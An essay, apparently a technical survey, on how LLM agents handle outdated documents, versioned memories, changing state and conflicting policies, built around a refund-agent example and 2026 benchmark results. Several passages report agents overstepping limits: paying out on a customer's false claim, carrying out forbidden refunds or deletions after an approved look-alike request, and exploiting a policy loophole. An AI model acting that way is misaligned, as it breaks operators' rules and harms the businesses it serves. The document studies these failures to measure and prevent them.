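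Someone also has to decide which date counts. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) includes a test on US Revenue Procedures, which the tax authority issues each autumn for the following year. A person filing a return in April needs the previous year's figures, but by then the latest document covers the current year. The rule "take the latest document issued before this date" was wrong in all 11 years tested. The refund agent has a similar problem with a machine bought in December 2026 and returned in January 2027. Better search can't resolve this unless the shop has specified whether the purchase date or the claim date determines which policy applies.

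Ahmed and colleagues tested their simpler formula on questions that each had one current and two outdated documents in the index. With correct dates, re-ranking lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with similarity search.

| Field and model | Similarity search | Re-ranked, correct dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
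| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

More than half of the answers were still poisoned after re-ranking. Without dates, three of the four combinations improved by at most 4 points and one got slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the formula never selected the current document in any field, which is worse than ignoring dates. A company could easily create this problem by moving its files to a new server and stamping them all with the date of the move.

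### What models do with an incomplete record

An operator might have a second model check whether the documents behind an answer are still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested such judges on internet standards, whose publisher keeps an exact list of which standard replaces which. They drew 48 replacements from the list and, for each, wrote an answer citing the old standard. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but no statement that one had replaced the other.

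Given only these texts, GPT-5.5 recognized 46 of the 48 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 43, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 37, and the open model Gemma 4 26B recognized 31. When the prompt also included the correct entry from the publisher's list, every judge caught at least 47, though a simple lookup would have caught all 48.

The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the list, so it showed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

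| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete list | The same, with a warning that the list is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges did worse with an incomplete list than with no list, even though they still had both texts. Changing "in force" to the accurate label "no replacement recorded" didn't help them catch the cases they had missed because of the list. They had some reason to trust the list, since they weren't told it had gaps. When a document has no recorded successor, a shop should therefore tell the model that its status is unknown instead of marking it as current.

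The warning also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 standards that a newer one had amended but not replaced. With the incomplete list, GPT-5.5 called none of these outdated, but with the warning it wrongly flagged eight. When the judges had only the texts, every amended standard they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one, which suggests that they relied partly on resemblance. Replacements with a different title were harder to detect, and Claude caught only 7 of 15. Models may do worse than they did here in a company whose new policies look nothing like the old ones.

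### A test of whether models can rank sources themselves

None of these experiments compares a current model with a filter that has the same information. Such a test would use invented company policies, so that the model couldn't know the answers from training, and would give it several versions at once. The newest document should govern in only some of the cases. In the rest, it could apply elsewhere, not have taken effect yet or be an old text with a new date.

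For each case, the model would first receive only the documents' issue dates, then their periods of validity as well, and finally links showing which documents replace others. Some of these records should be missing or wrong. Ordinary code would filter the same documents using the same records, and the experimenters would compare the refunds the agent paid under each method.

If the model matched the code whenever the records were correct, a shop could give the model the records and let it choose the document. The model would be better than the code if it also detected errors in the records without rejecting valid documents. If it matched the code only when the newest document was the right one, the shop should filter the documents before giving them to the model.

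## Do agents keep track of what has changed?

A shop may revise its refund terms once a year, but the facts of a single case can change several times in an hour, often through the agent's own actions. An agent's history is a log, a list of events in which each entry was true when the harness wrote it. Before it acts, the agent needs the present state, meaning what is true now. If $e_t$ is the event at step $t$ and $S_t$ is the state after it, then

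$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, e_t)$$

where $f$ applies one event to the previous state. State tracking means running this update as events arrive and storing the result. Without it, the model has to work out the state from the whole log each time it chooses an action.

For order 4418, the coffee machine, the refund agent's log might look like this:

| Time | Log entry | Still true at 10:00? |
|---|---|---|
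| 8:55 | The order record gives the address as 12 Mill Lane | No, the customer changed it at 9:40 |
| 9:00 | The agent reads the case file: "refund unpaid" | No, the agent edited the file at 9:21 |
| 9:15 | The supervisor approves a refund of 800 dollars | No, the agent used the approval at 9:20 |
| 9:20 | The agent refunds 800 dollars | Yes |
| 9:21 | The agent changes the case file to "refund paid" | Yes |
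| 9:40 | The customer changes the address to 3 Station Road | Yes |

Nothing in the first three entries marks them as out of date. An agent that relies on the 9:00 file and the 9:15 approval could pay the customer twice. The action check described earlier might let it, because the check looks for an approval with the right order number and amount, and that entry is still in the approval log after the payment. The condition should be

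$$\text{approved}(\text{order}, \text{amount}) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{used}(\text{approval})$$

and the payment software should set "used" itself, so that nothing depends on the model remembering the payment.

### Searching a memory with several versions

Agents that work for weeks usually search a store of memories instead of rereading everything. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested such searches on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or a politician's office. It stored each version of a fact as a sentence, in chronological order, so "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" was followed later by "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". The question was which team Sagan plays for now, and both sentences match it about equally well.

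Murshed tuned the methods on 424 of the facts and reported results for the other 468. Similarity search put an outdated value first for 53.0 per cent of queries. Re-ranking the two best matches by date put the current value first for 92.5 per cent. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, it did so only 53.3 per cent of the time, probably because the two best matches can both be outdated.

Re-ranking also leaves the old versions in the results. To measure this, Murshed introduced contamination@5:

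$$\text{contamination@5} = \frac{\text{queries whose top five results hold a current and an outdated version}}{\text{all queries}}$$

Suppose the refund agent searches its memory for the address on order 4418. Three different searches return these results, followed by three memories about other orders:

| Rank | Search A | Search B | Search C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4418: 3 Station Road | 4418: 3 Station Road | 4418: 12 Mill Lane |
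| 2 | 4418: 12 Mill Lane | 4419: 8 Park Street | 4419: 8 Park Street |
| Contaminated? | Yes | No | No |

If these were the only queries, contamination@5 would be one third. Search C counts as clean even though it returns only the wrong address, so contamination@5 is useful only alongside the share of queries whose results include the current value.

Murshed then gave each method's top five results, without dates, to two reader models, which answered the question from them.

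| Method | Current value first | Contamination@5 | Qwen2.5-14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Re-ranked by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Lookup by name, all versions kept | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Lookup by name, old versions replaced | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

The last two methods returned the same first result for every query and differed only in the remaining four, yet the readers' accuracy differed by 65.6 and 29.5 points. A developer who measured only the first result would have rated the two methods as equal.

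The contradictions did harm, though, because the statements had no dates, so a reader couldn't tell which was current. Re-ranking made Qwen less accurate than plain similarity search, but when Murshed listed the same results in reverse order, Qwen became more accurate than with similarity search. Qwen had probably assumed that the last statement listed was the most recent. When Murshed showed the year of each statement, Qwen scored 98.3 per cent with both lookup methods, and GLM scored 95.7 and 97.2 per cent. A harness that can reliably date each memory therefore gets most of the benefit of replacing old versions, with almost no extra work.

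### Recognizing the same fact

Software can replace an old statement with a new one only if it recognizes that both describe the same fact. This is easy when both contain "Marcelo Ebrard", but harder when the second begins "Ebrard now occupies the office of", because the full name accounted for much of the similarity between them. Murshed repeated the test, shortening the name in every later statement that allowed it. The table shows how often the current value came first.

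| How the software matches statements | Full names | Shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Overall similarity of the sentences | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| A language model decides (GLM-4.6) | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| A list of every short form | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Similar spelling, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |

The spelling method compares groups of three letters. "Ebrard" has four such groups, and all four occur among the twelve in "Marcelo Ebrard" (counting the space), so the overlap is

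$$\frac{4}{12} \approx 0.33$$

This can be enough to pick the right person from a list of known names. But the method can't connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, because the two share no groups. For real nicknames like this one, the list of short forms did better.

The language model's errors were mostly cases where it treated versions of the same fact as separate facts. The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because it had to judge from the text alone, while the spelling method had a list of all 468 people and organizations. The spelling method also got worse with a larger list of 2,995 names. A shop can avoid much of this trouble by using order numbers, which don't vary the way names do, although customers will still write "my machine" instead.

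### How Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem replace memories

These three software libraries add long-term memory to an agent. Murshed ran them on 150 of the facts, using full names and Qwen2.5-14B as the reader. Qwen also managed the memories, except where noted in the table.

| System | Contamination@5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 97.3% | 57.3% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 59.3% | 72.0% |
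| Mem0 2.0.11 | 94.7% | 62.7% |
| Graphiti, default search | 94.7% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid entries first | 12.0% | 89.3% |
| LangMem | 17.3% | 83.3% |
| LangMem, managed by GLM-4.6 | 75.3% | 61.3% |

In the older Mem0 release, a model compares each new statement with similar memories and decides whether to add, update or delete a memory, or do nothing. But an update often changed a memory's label without changing its text. For 84 of the 150 questions, the results included a memory marked as updated that still gave the old value. In normal use, the newer release only adds memories, and it turned 329 statements into 857 memories.

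Graphiti keeps old facts and marks them invalid. The marking worked fairly well, with 157 marks for 179 replacements. However, Graphiti's default search ignores the marks, and ranking valid entries first raised the reader's score by 30 points.

LangMem has a model rewrite related memories in place. When GLM-4.6 did this, it merged statements into career histories such as "Honda (2000–2003), Yamaha (2004–2010)". Some included jobs after 2020 that the statements hadn't mentioned. The benchmark counts such an answer as wrong even if it is true today, so the score of 61.3 per cent is a little harsh. But a shop wouldn't want its agent to add facts from the model's training to a customer's record.

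Murshed also rebuilt a research method, ERASE, which edits the stored facts nearest to each new statement. It reached 98.0 per cent with GLM-4.6. With Qwen, it deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3 per cent of the questions no version of the fact was left in the results. These tests are small, but they show that knowing the name of a method is little help in predicting how well it will work. An operator should test an agent by storing two versions of a fact and checking what its search returns.

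### Stated and implied changes

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested whether models use an updated fact once the search has found it. The prompt stated that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. For each of 74 questions, they compared two contexts of four statements. Both contained the current fact, but one also included the outdated fact in place of an unrelated statement. Including the outdated fact lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 100 to 44.6 per cent and Qwen3-14B's from 100 to 87.8 per cent.

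Adding more text also lowered accuracy. In a related test on 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 45 to 32 per cent as the search results grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though they always included the newest statement.

The models made many errors with numbered statements here, whereas years almost eliminated errors in StaleBench, probably because these "updates" were false in the real world. One gave Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated statement correctly gave Pierre Beaumarchais. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been biased toward the familiar answer. The models were also small. A refund agent has no prior knowledge of a customer's address, so I expect it to make fewer errors of this kind.

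Many changes are implied rather than stated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which a later remark only implies that an earlier fact no longer holds. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers put both remarks into chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three kinds of question. CUPMEM, in the last column, is their own memory system, which runs on GPT-4o-mini.

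| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Does the user still commute by cycling?" | 80.5% | 22.0% | 19.8% | 90.0% |
| False premise: "Since the user rides every day, plan the bike's maintenance" | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 76.5% |
| Practical: "Suggest a commute plan for this week" | 63.0% | 23.0% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

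Gemini had the best score of any model without a separate memory system. It usually detected the change when asked directly, but often accepted the old fact when the question took it for granted. Customers also take old facts for granted. For example, someone who hasn't checked their bank account may write "since my refund hasn't been paid yet" after the refund has arrived.

Some of the cases are debatable. In one, a user has grown used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the model is supposed to infer that the user has moved. The user could just as well be on a trip, and a good assistant would ask. Still, the two experiments suggest that models handle a change much better when it is stated and given a date than when it is only implied.

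When a new message arrives, CUPMEM uses a model to decide which older memories to keep, retire, replace or mark as uncertain. It also looks for facts that depend on the one that changed. Its lead over Gemini comes mostly from rejecting false premises, and it did much worse than Gemini on practical questions. In LightMem, an existing memory system without CUPMEM's review step, the three closest matches to new evidence included the old evidence in 60.5 per cent of cases, but the system marked only 3.3 per cent of those old entries as needing an update.

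### The tea that wasn't in the game

An agent's record of its situation can also be wrong from the start, as in Breunig's example of Gemini 2.5 Pro looking for tea in Pokémon Blue, which doesn't require it. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the guard in the game accepts water, soda or lemonade from a vending machine, but Gemini several times went back to believing it needed tea.

The independent developer Joel Zhang built the harness with several features to keep the agent on course. It replaced the list of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and condensed those summaries every 1,000 turns. Gemini also kept a list of goals, and every 25 turns a second copy of Gemini read the same context and pointed out mistakes. But after the agent had spent hours looking for tea, a summary would naturally mention that it needed tea. Google reports that false information in the goals and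 summaries could take a very long time to undo, and that the second copy sometimes caused such fixations.

The harness filled in the map using ordinary code that read the game's memory and added each tile as the agent explored it. The model wrote the goals, so a false belief about tea could end up in them, but it couldn't alter the map.

For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. The model avoided several such errors, though Google thinks the instruction also deprived it of useful knowledge. PC Gamer reported that the playing time fell from over 813 hours to 406.5. Zhang had made other changes too, so the instruction may not explain the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, but any agent that rereads its own notes could get stuck in the same way.

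### Keeping an explicit record

In a keyed record, each fact has a key that names the thing and the property, such as (order 4418, address). *LatticeMind* (2026) describes an update loop for claims about the state of software, which would work like this for the refund agent:

1. The software extracts a claim from the new message: the address for order 4418 is 3 Station Road.
2. It looks up the key and finds the current value, 12 Mill Lane.
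3. It compares the two by strength of evidence and by date, and asks a language model only if there is a tie.
4. It marks the winner as current and keeps the loser as superseded or contested.
5. It gives the agent the current values, any contested ones and a list of changes.

Instead of marking the old value as in step 4, the software can overwrite it. In Murshed's test with full names and a good matching method, both approaches put the current value first for 97.2 per cent of queries. Marking takes about twice the space, since it left 995 statements in the store and overwriting left 467. But marking lets someone recover a statement that the software replaced by mistake, which is probably worth the extra space, provided that the search takes the marks into account.

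An agent should sometimes keep the old value alongside the new one. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) separates three cases: the world has changed, the user is correcting an error, or both values are valid in different contexts. For example, a customer may have a home address and a work address. If the key is only (customer, address), the software will discard one of them.

For facts that another system holds, the agent can simply read them again before it acts. It can reopen a file before editing it, or look up an address before sending a return label. This costs a tool call and takes a little time. Someone could still change the file between the reading and the edit, so many databases attach a version number and accept an edit only if

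$$v_{\text{now}} = v_{\text{read}}$$

For the same reason, the payment software should mark an approval as used in the same operation that sends the money, so that two requests can't both rely on it. Rereading doesn't help with facts that exist only in the conversation, such as a customer's remark that the replacement has arrived.

### Errors in the record

Wrong merges do the most damage when software overwrites one statement with another, because the lost statement can't be recovered. Murshed counted stored entries that mixed different facts. Using the list of short forms produced 2 such entries when statements used full names and 25 when they used short ones. Matching by overall similarity produced 40 with full names and 98 with short ones. If a shop's software merged the records of two customers called J. Harris, it might keep only one address, and the agent could send one customer's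 return label to the other.

Overwriting can also fail when statements arrive out of order. When the newest statement arrived before the one it replaced for 10 per cent of facts, overwriting by exact name put the current value first for 87.5 per cent of queries, down from 97.2 per cent. When this happened for 50 per cent of facts, the figure fell to 48.6 per cent. Contamination stayed at zero throughout, so in these failures the model received an outdated value with nothing to contradict it. Overwriting only when the new statement had a later date prevented these errors, but it failed just as badly when Murshed shuffled the dates.

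Software that discards exact repeats can keep an outdated value when a fact changes back. If a customer moves from Mill Lane to Station Road and then returns, the software will drop the second mention of Mill Lane and keep Station Road as the current address. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) found this flaw in a resolver that labelled 81.2 per cent of memories correctly. GPT-4o-mini behaved correctly 60.0 per cent of the time with or without the resolver's labels, and 77.4 per cent of the time with perfect labels. A mostly accurate record may therefore be no more useful than no record, at least with that model.

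Sometimes values conflict and nobody can yet tell which is right. *MoM* (2026) tested this with two reports that placed the same object in different locations, and a later check that settled the matter. Keeping both reports, flagging the conflict and then recording the outcome led to correct answers 97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent for a store that simply kept all the text. A store that keeps only the latest report has no record of the conflict. But software has to detect a conflict before it can flag it, and in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) a detector that looked for opposing words found only 18.1 per cent of the conflicts.

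Keeping the record up to date also takes computing time. Graphiti made 3.9 model calls per statement and took 3.6 hours to process 329 statements on local hardware. That would be wasteful for an order address that the shop's own database already holds.

### Could the history be enough?

If a model could reliably work out the present state from a dated log, a shop could avoid most of these errors by not keeping a second record of the conversation. The existing tests don't show whether current models can do this. StaleBench gave its reader models only five search results, while STALE gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the full history but tested only implied changes.

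*Contract Memory Compiler* (2026) has a suitable design because it varies only the records shown to the model and keeps the extracted facts, model and prompt the same. The model scored 5 per cent when given the raw history, but a length limit cut records from that history for 600 of the 800 questions.

A better test would run one of the newest models in a simulated shop, with a history that fits in its context window and a date on every entry. One group of agents would work from the history alone, another from the history plus a keyed record, and a third from the record alone. The experimenters would vary how often each fact changes, include values that change back, and state some changes and only imply others. They would count double payments and misdirected parcels.

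If agents with only the history did as well as the others even after many changes, shops would need records only for things like used approvals, where one mistake is expensive. If those agents made more errors with each change, the case for a separate record would be strong. Implied changes need to be counted separately, because a keyed record can help with them only if the software that writes it detects them.

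## Do agents apply the right policy to the case at hand?

A shop can keep its documents current and its order records accurate and still have an agent that pays the wrong refund. The agent also has to work out which policy covers the case. Suppose the coffee machine shop has these terms for damaged goods:

- **US store:** private customers get a refund if they report the damage within 30 days.
- **Canadian store:** private customers get an exchange, or a refund if the shop has no replacement in stock.
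- **Business accounts:** customers in both countries get store credit. This rule takes precedence over the regional terms.

The refund agent can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | Case | What the agent does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to find the governing rule | A private customer in Toronto reports a broken machine | Finds only the US terms and pays a refund | Exchange the machine |
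| Missing an exception | The same machine is out of stock | Insists on an exchange | Pay a refund |
| Resolving a conflict wrongly | A café in Toronto has a business account | Follows the Canadian terms and sends a new machine | Give store credit |
| Misbinding | A private customer in Boston writes just after a business customer | Gives the private customer store credit | Pay a refund |

Better search would prevent only the first mistake. In the other three cases, the agent has already read the right terms.

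### A simulated customer and a final check

The best-known tests of whether agents apply the right policy belong to the τ-bench (tau-bench) family. A language model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools that read and change a database, and has to obey a written policy. The test then compares the final database with the correct one. *FraudBench* (2026) explains that the second version, τ²-bench, also gives the customer tools, so the customer and agent have to coordinate.

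The database check makes scoring objective. If a customer talks the refund agent into paying 800 dollars when the policy allows only an exchange, the payment is recorded in the database and the agent fails, however well it explained itself. But the check doesn't show which of the four errors the agent made.

An agent may handle a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ independent attempts at a task. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

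$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. The benchmark then averages this over the tasks.

Suppose the refund agent attempts ten tasks four times each. It succeeds every time on three tasks, twice on four tasks and never on the other three. Then

$$\text{pass}^1 = \frac{3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0}{10} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^4 = \frac{3}{10} = 0.3$$

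The agent succeeds in half of its attempts, but the shop can rely on it for only three of the ten tasks.

### Finding policies in 698 documents

Leading models now routinely pass more than 80 per cent of attempts in the older airline, retail and telecom tests, according to *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company that created the tests. They do much worse when they have to find the policies themselves.

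For that version, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented bank with 698 documents on its products and staff procedures, about 195,000 tokens in all. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the right document can't take the right action. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it because of the card's policy and recent transactions. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), code scores 96 of the 97 tasks without a model's judgement.

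When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best pass^1 was 25.5 per cent, from GPT-5.2. Sierra later reported 37.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the start of December, Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, listed Qwen3.8 Max first, with 51.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5. The best score has roughly doubled in nine months, but different testers ran the models, and some of the gain may come from their setups.

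Reliability has improved too. GPT-5.5 reached a pass^4 of 20.6 per cent. Sierra compares this with 9.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 had already reached 13.4 per cent with another search method, so the gain is smaller than it looks. If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4 per cent chance on every task, its pass^4 would be only

$$0.374^4 \approx 0.02$$

Its actual score is ten times higher, so it must solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A shop could therefore test each type of refund separately and hand the unreliable types to a person.

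Agents can also get most steps right and still score low, because small error rates compound over many calls, as they do over many rules. If each task required 9.5 calls and an agent had an independent 90 per cent chance of making each one correctly, it would pass about 37 per cent of tasks.

### With the needed documents supplied

Shi and colleagues also gave the agents exactly the documents each task required, to separate search failures from reasoning failures. The table compares each model's results in this setup with its best result when it had to search.

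| Model | Agent searches | Needed documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |

GPT-5.2 failed 74.5 per cent of attempts when it had to search for documents and 67.3 per cent when it was given all the documents it needed. Perfect search would therefore have prevented only about a tenth of its failures, and about a fifth of those by Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the remaining failures, the agent left the database in the wrong state even with those documents.

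These models are about a year old. Neither Sierra's update nor Artificial Analysis' ranking includes scores for newer models with the documents supplied, so it's unclear how much of the recent progress comes from better search and how much from better reasoning. Search has improved. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and the strongest agents searched again whenever the customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency.

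Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed attempts, then grouped the explanations. The table gives the four patterns they highlight.

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor searches and unfounded assumptions | 23% | A customer asks which account has the best referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
| Products and policies that affect one another | 14.5% | The agent recommends a card that raises a savings rate, although another account pays more without it |
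| Trusting the customer | 4% | A customer claims that the bank has approved all disputes, and the agent pays out while one is still under review |
| Steps in the wrong order | 5% | The agent requests a higher credit limit during a dispute, which makes the bank reject it automatically |

These patterns cover less than half of the failures, and a model's explanation of a failure may be wrong. Still, an agent can make several of the mistakes in the table even with the right document open.

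*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a smaller test on refunds. The policy required the agent to check the customer's entitlement, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declined, the agent had to offer a 50 per cent service credit before considering a refund. Agents retrieved the current policy in 89 of 90 trials but succeeded in only 53. Success depended partly on the agent's design, with the three designs succeeding in 22, 19 and 12 of 30 trials each.

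### Exceptions

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested exceptions more directly. A model read a policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then had to list every rule the chatbot had broken. At the first level, the policy had about 16 independent rules. At the second, it had about 29, including exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make one stricter. Everything fitted within 4,000 tokens, so the models had no long input to search.

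GPT-5.5 found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0 per cent of cases at the first level and 35.3 per cent at the second. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 58.1 to 30.4. It's tempting to blame the exceptions, but the number of rules could explain much of the drop. A model that judged every rule correctly with a probability of 0.963, independently, would get the whole set right with a probability of

$$0.963^{16} \approx 0.55 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.963^{29} \approx 0.34$$

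These figures are close to GPT-5.5's actual results, even though the calculation treats exceptions as no harder than other rules. The errors are better evidence that exceptions are harder, because exceptions made up less than a fifth of the rules at the second level but were the largest source of error for most models.

The model often applied an exception because of one phrase and missed other details that ruled the exception out. The refund agent would make this mistake if a customer in Toronto wrote "I can't find this machine anywhere" and the agent paid a refund without checking the shop's own stock.

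Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already put together. Its score rose from 35.3 to 51.5 per cent at the second level but fell slightly at the first. This suggests that a shop should store each exception with the rule it changes, so that the agent doesn't have to find and connect them.

*PolicyBank* (2026) examined τ-bench tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and found that some policies stated a general ban but omitted valid exceptions. An agent that followed such a policy exactly as written would turn away customers the company meant to help.

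### When two rules cover one case

A policy may also leave a conflict unresolved. In the airline policy of τ²-bench, one clause forbids changes to basic economy flights and another lets every passenger change cabin. The policy doesn't settle whether a passenger can upgrade first and then change the flight. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found that some agents tried this and others refused. A later version of the benchmark treats the upgrade as allowed in one task and forbidden in another, without changing the clause.

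Such gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 passed 32.1 per cent of its attempts at those seven and 64.5 per cent at the others, while two other models scored only about five points lower on the seven. The figures are rough because each model made only 28 attempts at the affected tasks, but they suggest that part of a policy-following score depends on whether the model happens to fill the gaps as the test's writer intended. Cao found no affected tasks among the 114 in retail, where the policy is simpler and the tools reject most doubtful actions.

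Scorers make mistakes as well. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine other tests of policy decisions. One scorer deleted decimal points, which turned a correct answer of $259,487.13 into nearly $26 million. Fixing the scorer raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. The audit didn't include τ-Knowledge, and two independent reviewers had checked each of that test's tasks.

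The shop can avoid some of these problems by writing down its order of precedence. Agents usually rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and a retrieved document should govern only if the operator has said that its source is binding. This ranking prevents a customer from changing the refund terms, but it doesn't settle the case of the café in Toronto, because both the Canadian terms and the business terms come from the shop.

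Policy software applies fixed rules to such conflicts. In Amazon's Cedar language, a ban always overrides a permission, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Engines*, explain. A general ban on Canadian refunds would therefore block the refund for an out-of-stock machine, even if a second policy permitted it. The shop has to write the exception into the ban:

$$\text{forbid if} \quad \text{region} = \text{Canada} \;\wedge\; \text{class} = \text{private} \;\wedge\; \text{replacement in stock}$$

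Cedar also skips any policy that causes an error and reports the error separately. If it skips the ban, the refund may go through.

### The policy that never reached the checker

Software can make a similar mistake without any error message. In the central example of *Beyond Policy Engines*, an action needs approval under both of two policies. The first permits it and the second forbids it, but the software passes only the first to the checker. The checker correctly returns "allow" for that policy, and the forbidden action goes ahead.

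Suppose every refund has to satisfy both the refund terms and the finance department's fraud rules. A private customer in Boston reports a broken 400-dollar machine after ten days, which the refund terms cover, but wants the money sent to a stranger's bank account, which the fraud rules forbid. If the harness loads only the refund terms, the agent will pay. A better model or a flawless action check wouldn't help, because neither would have the fraud rules.

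Wang and colleagues propose an independent list of the sources that each action requires. The software must not derive this list from whatever policies it happened to load. If $R(c)$ is the set of sources required for action $c$ and $L(c)$ the set it loaded, then the action may proceed only if

$$R(c) \subseteq L(c) \;\wedge\; \text{Eval}(c, L(c)) = \text{allow}$$

The full design also checks who issued each policy, its exact version, and whether the checker evaluated the same action the agent is about to take. A missing or expired policy still counts as required, so the software rejects the action or marks it as unresolved instead of letting it through.

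The refund agent's list could be short: the terms for the customer's region, the terms for the customer's class, and the fraud rules. But the software can't detect a missing entry, just as it can't detect a missing rule.

Wang and colleagues, who work at a security company, tested the design on 72 scenarios, each with two policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. Of the 144 results, 135 matched expectations, and the other nine were outside what the design supports or claims to do. In 24 of the matching results, the software stopped before it called an engine. Only six of the remaining 111 ended with the action allowed, so the tests mostly cover blocking bad requests.

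A later review found that the software could still admit a payment request with a required field missing. The second implementation, written to check the first, had the same flaw. The tests involved no AI agents or real payments. They show that the check can catch omissions its designers planned for, but they don't measure how often an agent's harness leaves out a required policy.

### When a correct decision misleads the next one

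Misbinding can happen even when every required policy is loaded. Santos-Grueiro, whose study defines the term, had less evidence for misbinding than for lost or weakened rules. Tian, Wang and colleagues have since measured a closely related error in 13 small open models (*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, 2026).

Each model worked through ten requests to delete files, pay refunds or remove software packages. The seventh was one it should have refused, such as a refund above the approval limit without a manager's approval. The third was either an ordinary request or one that resembled the forbidden request but was allowed, such as a large refund that a manager had approved. The table shows how often models carried out the forbidden request.

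| Model | After an ordinary request | After an approved look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 1.1% |

All 13 models did worse after the look-alike, although for two of them the difference could be due to chance. The results come from the settings with the largest effect for each model, so they probably overstate the usual risk.

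The models seem to have copied their earlier decision. When Tian and colleagues edited the history to show the model skipping the look-alike request, the model became more likely to skip the forbidden one too. Making the same edit to an ordinary request had only about a fifth of the effect. Violations also rose as the two refund amounts became more alike. The refund agent would be most likely to pay an unapproved request that came just after an approved 800-dollar refund and was for a similar sum.

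Writing each request's status next to it removed at least 87 per cent of the effect in every model tested, more than repeating the rule did. This gives the model the answer, but a shop's software already records whether an approval exists, so it can easily add "approved: no" to the order. Tian and colleagues also trained 12 of the models on pairs of approved and forbidden requests, which raised the share of safe runs to nearly 100 per cent.

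The main test may overstate the problem for the refund agent, because the models couldn't reason before acting and had to infer rules that the instructions never stated. However, four models showed the same tendency in the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the rule was explicit and reasoning was switched on.

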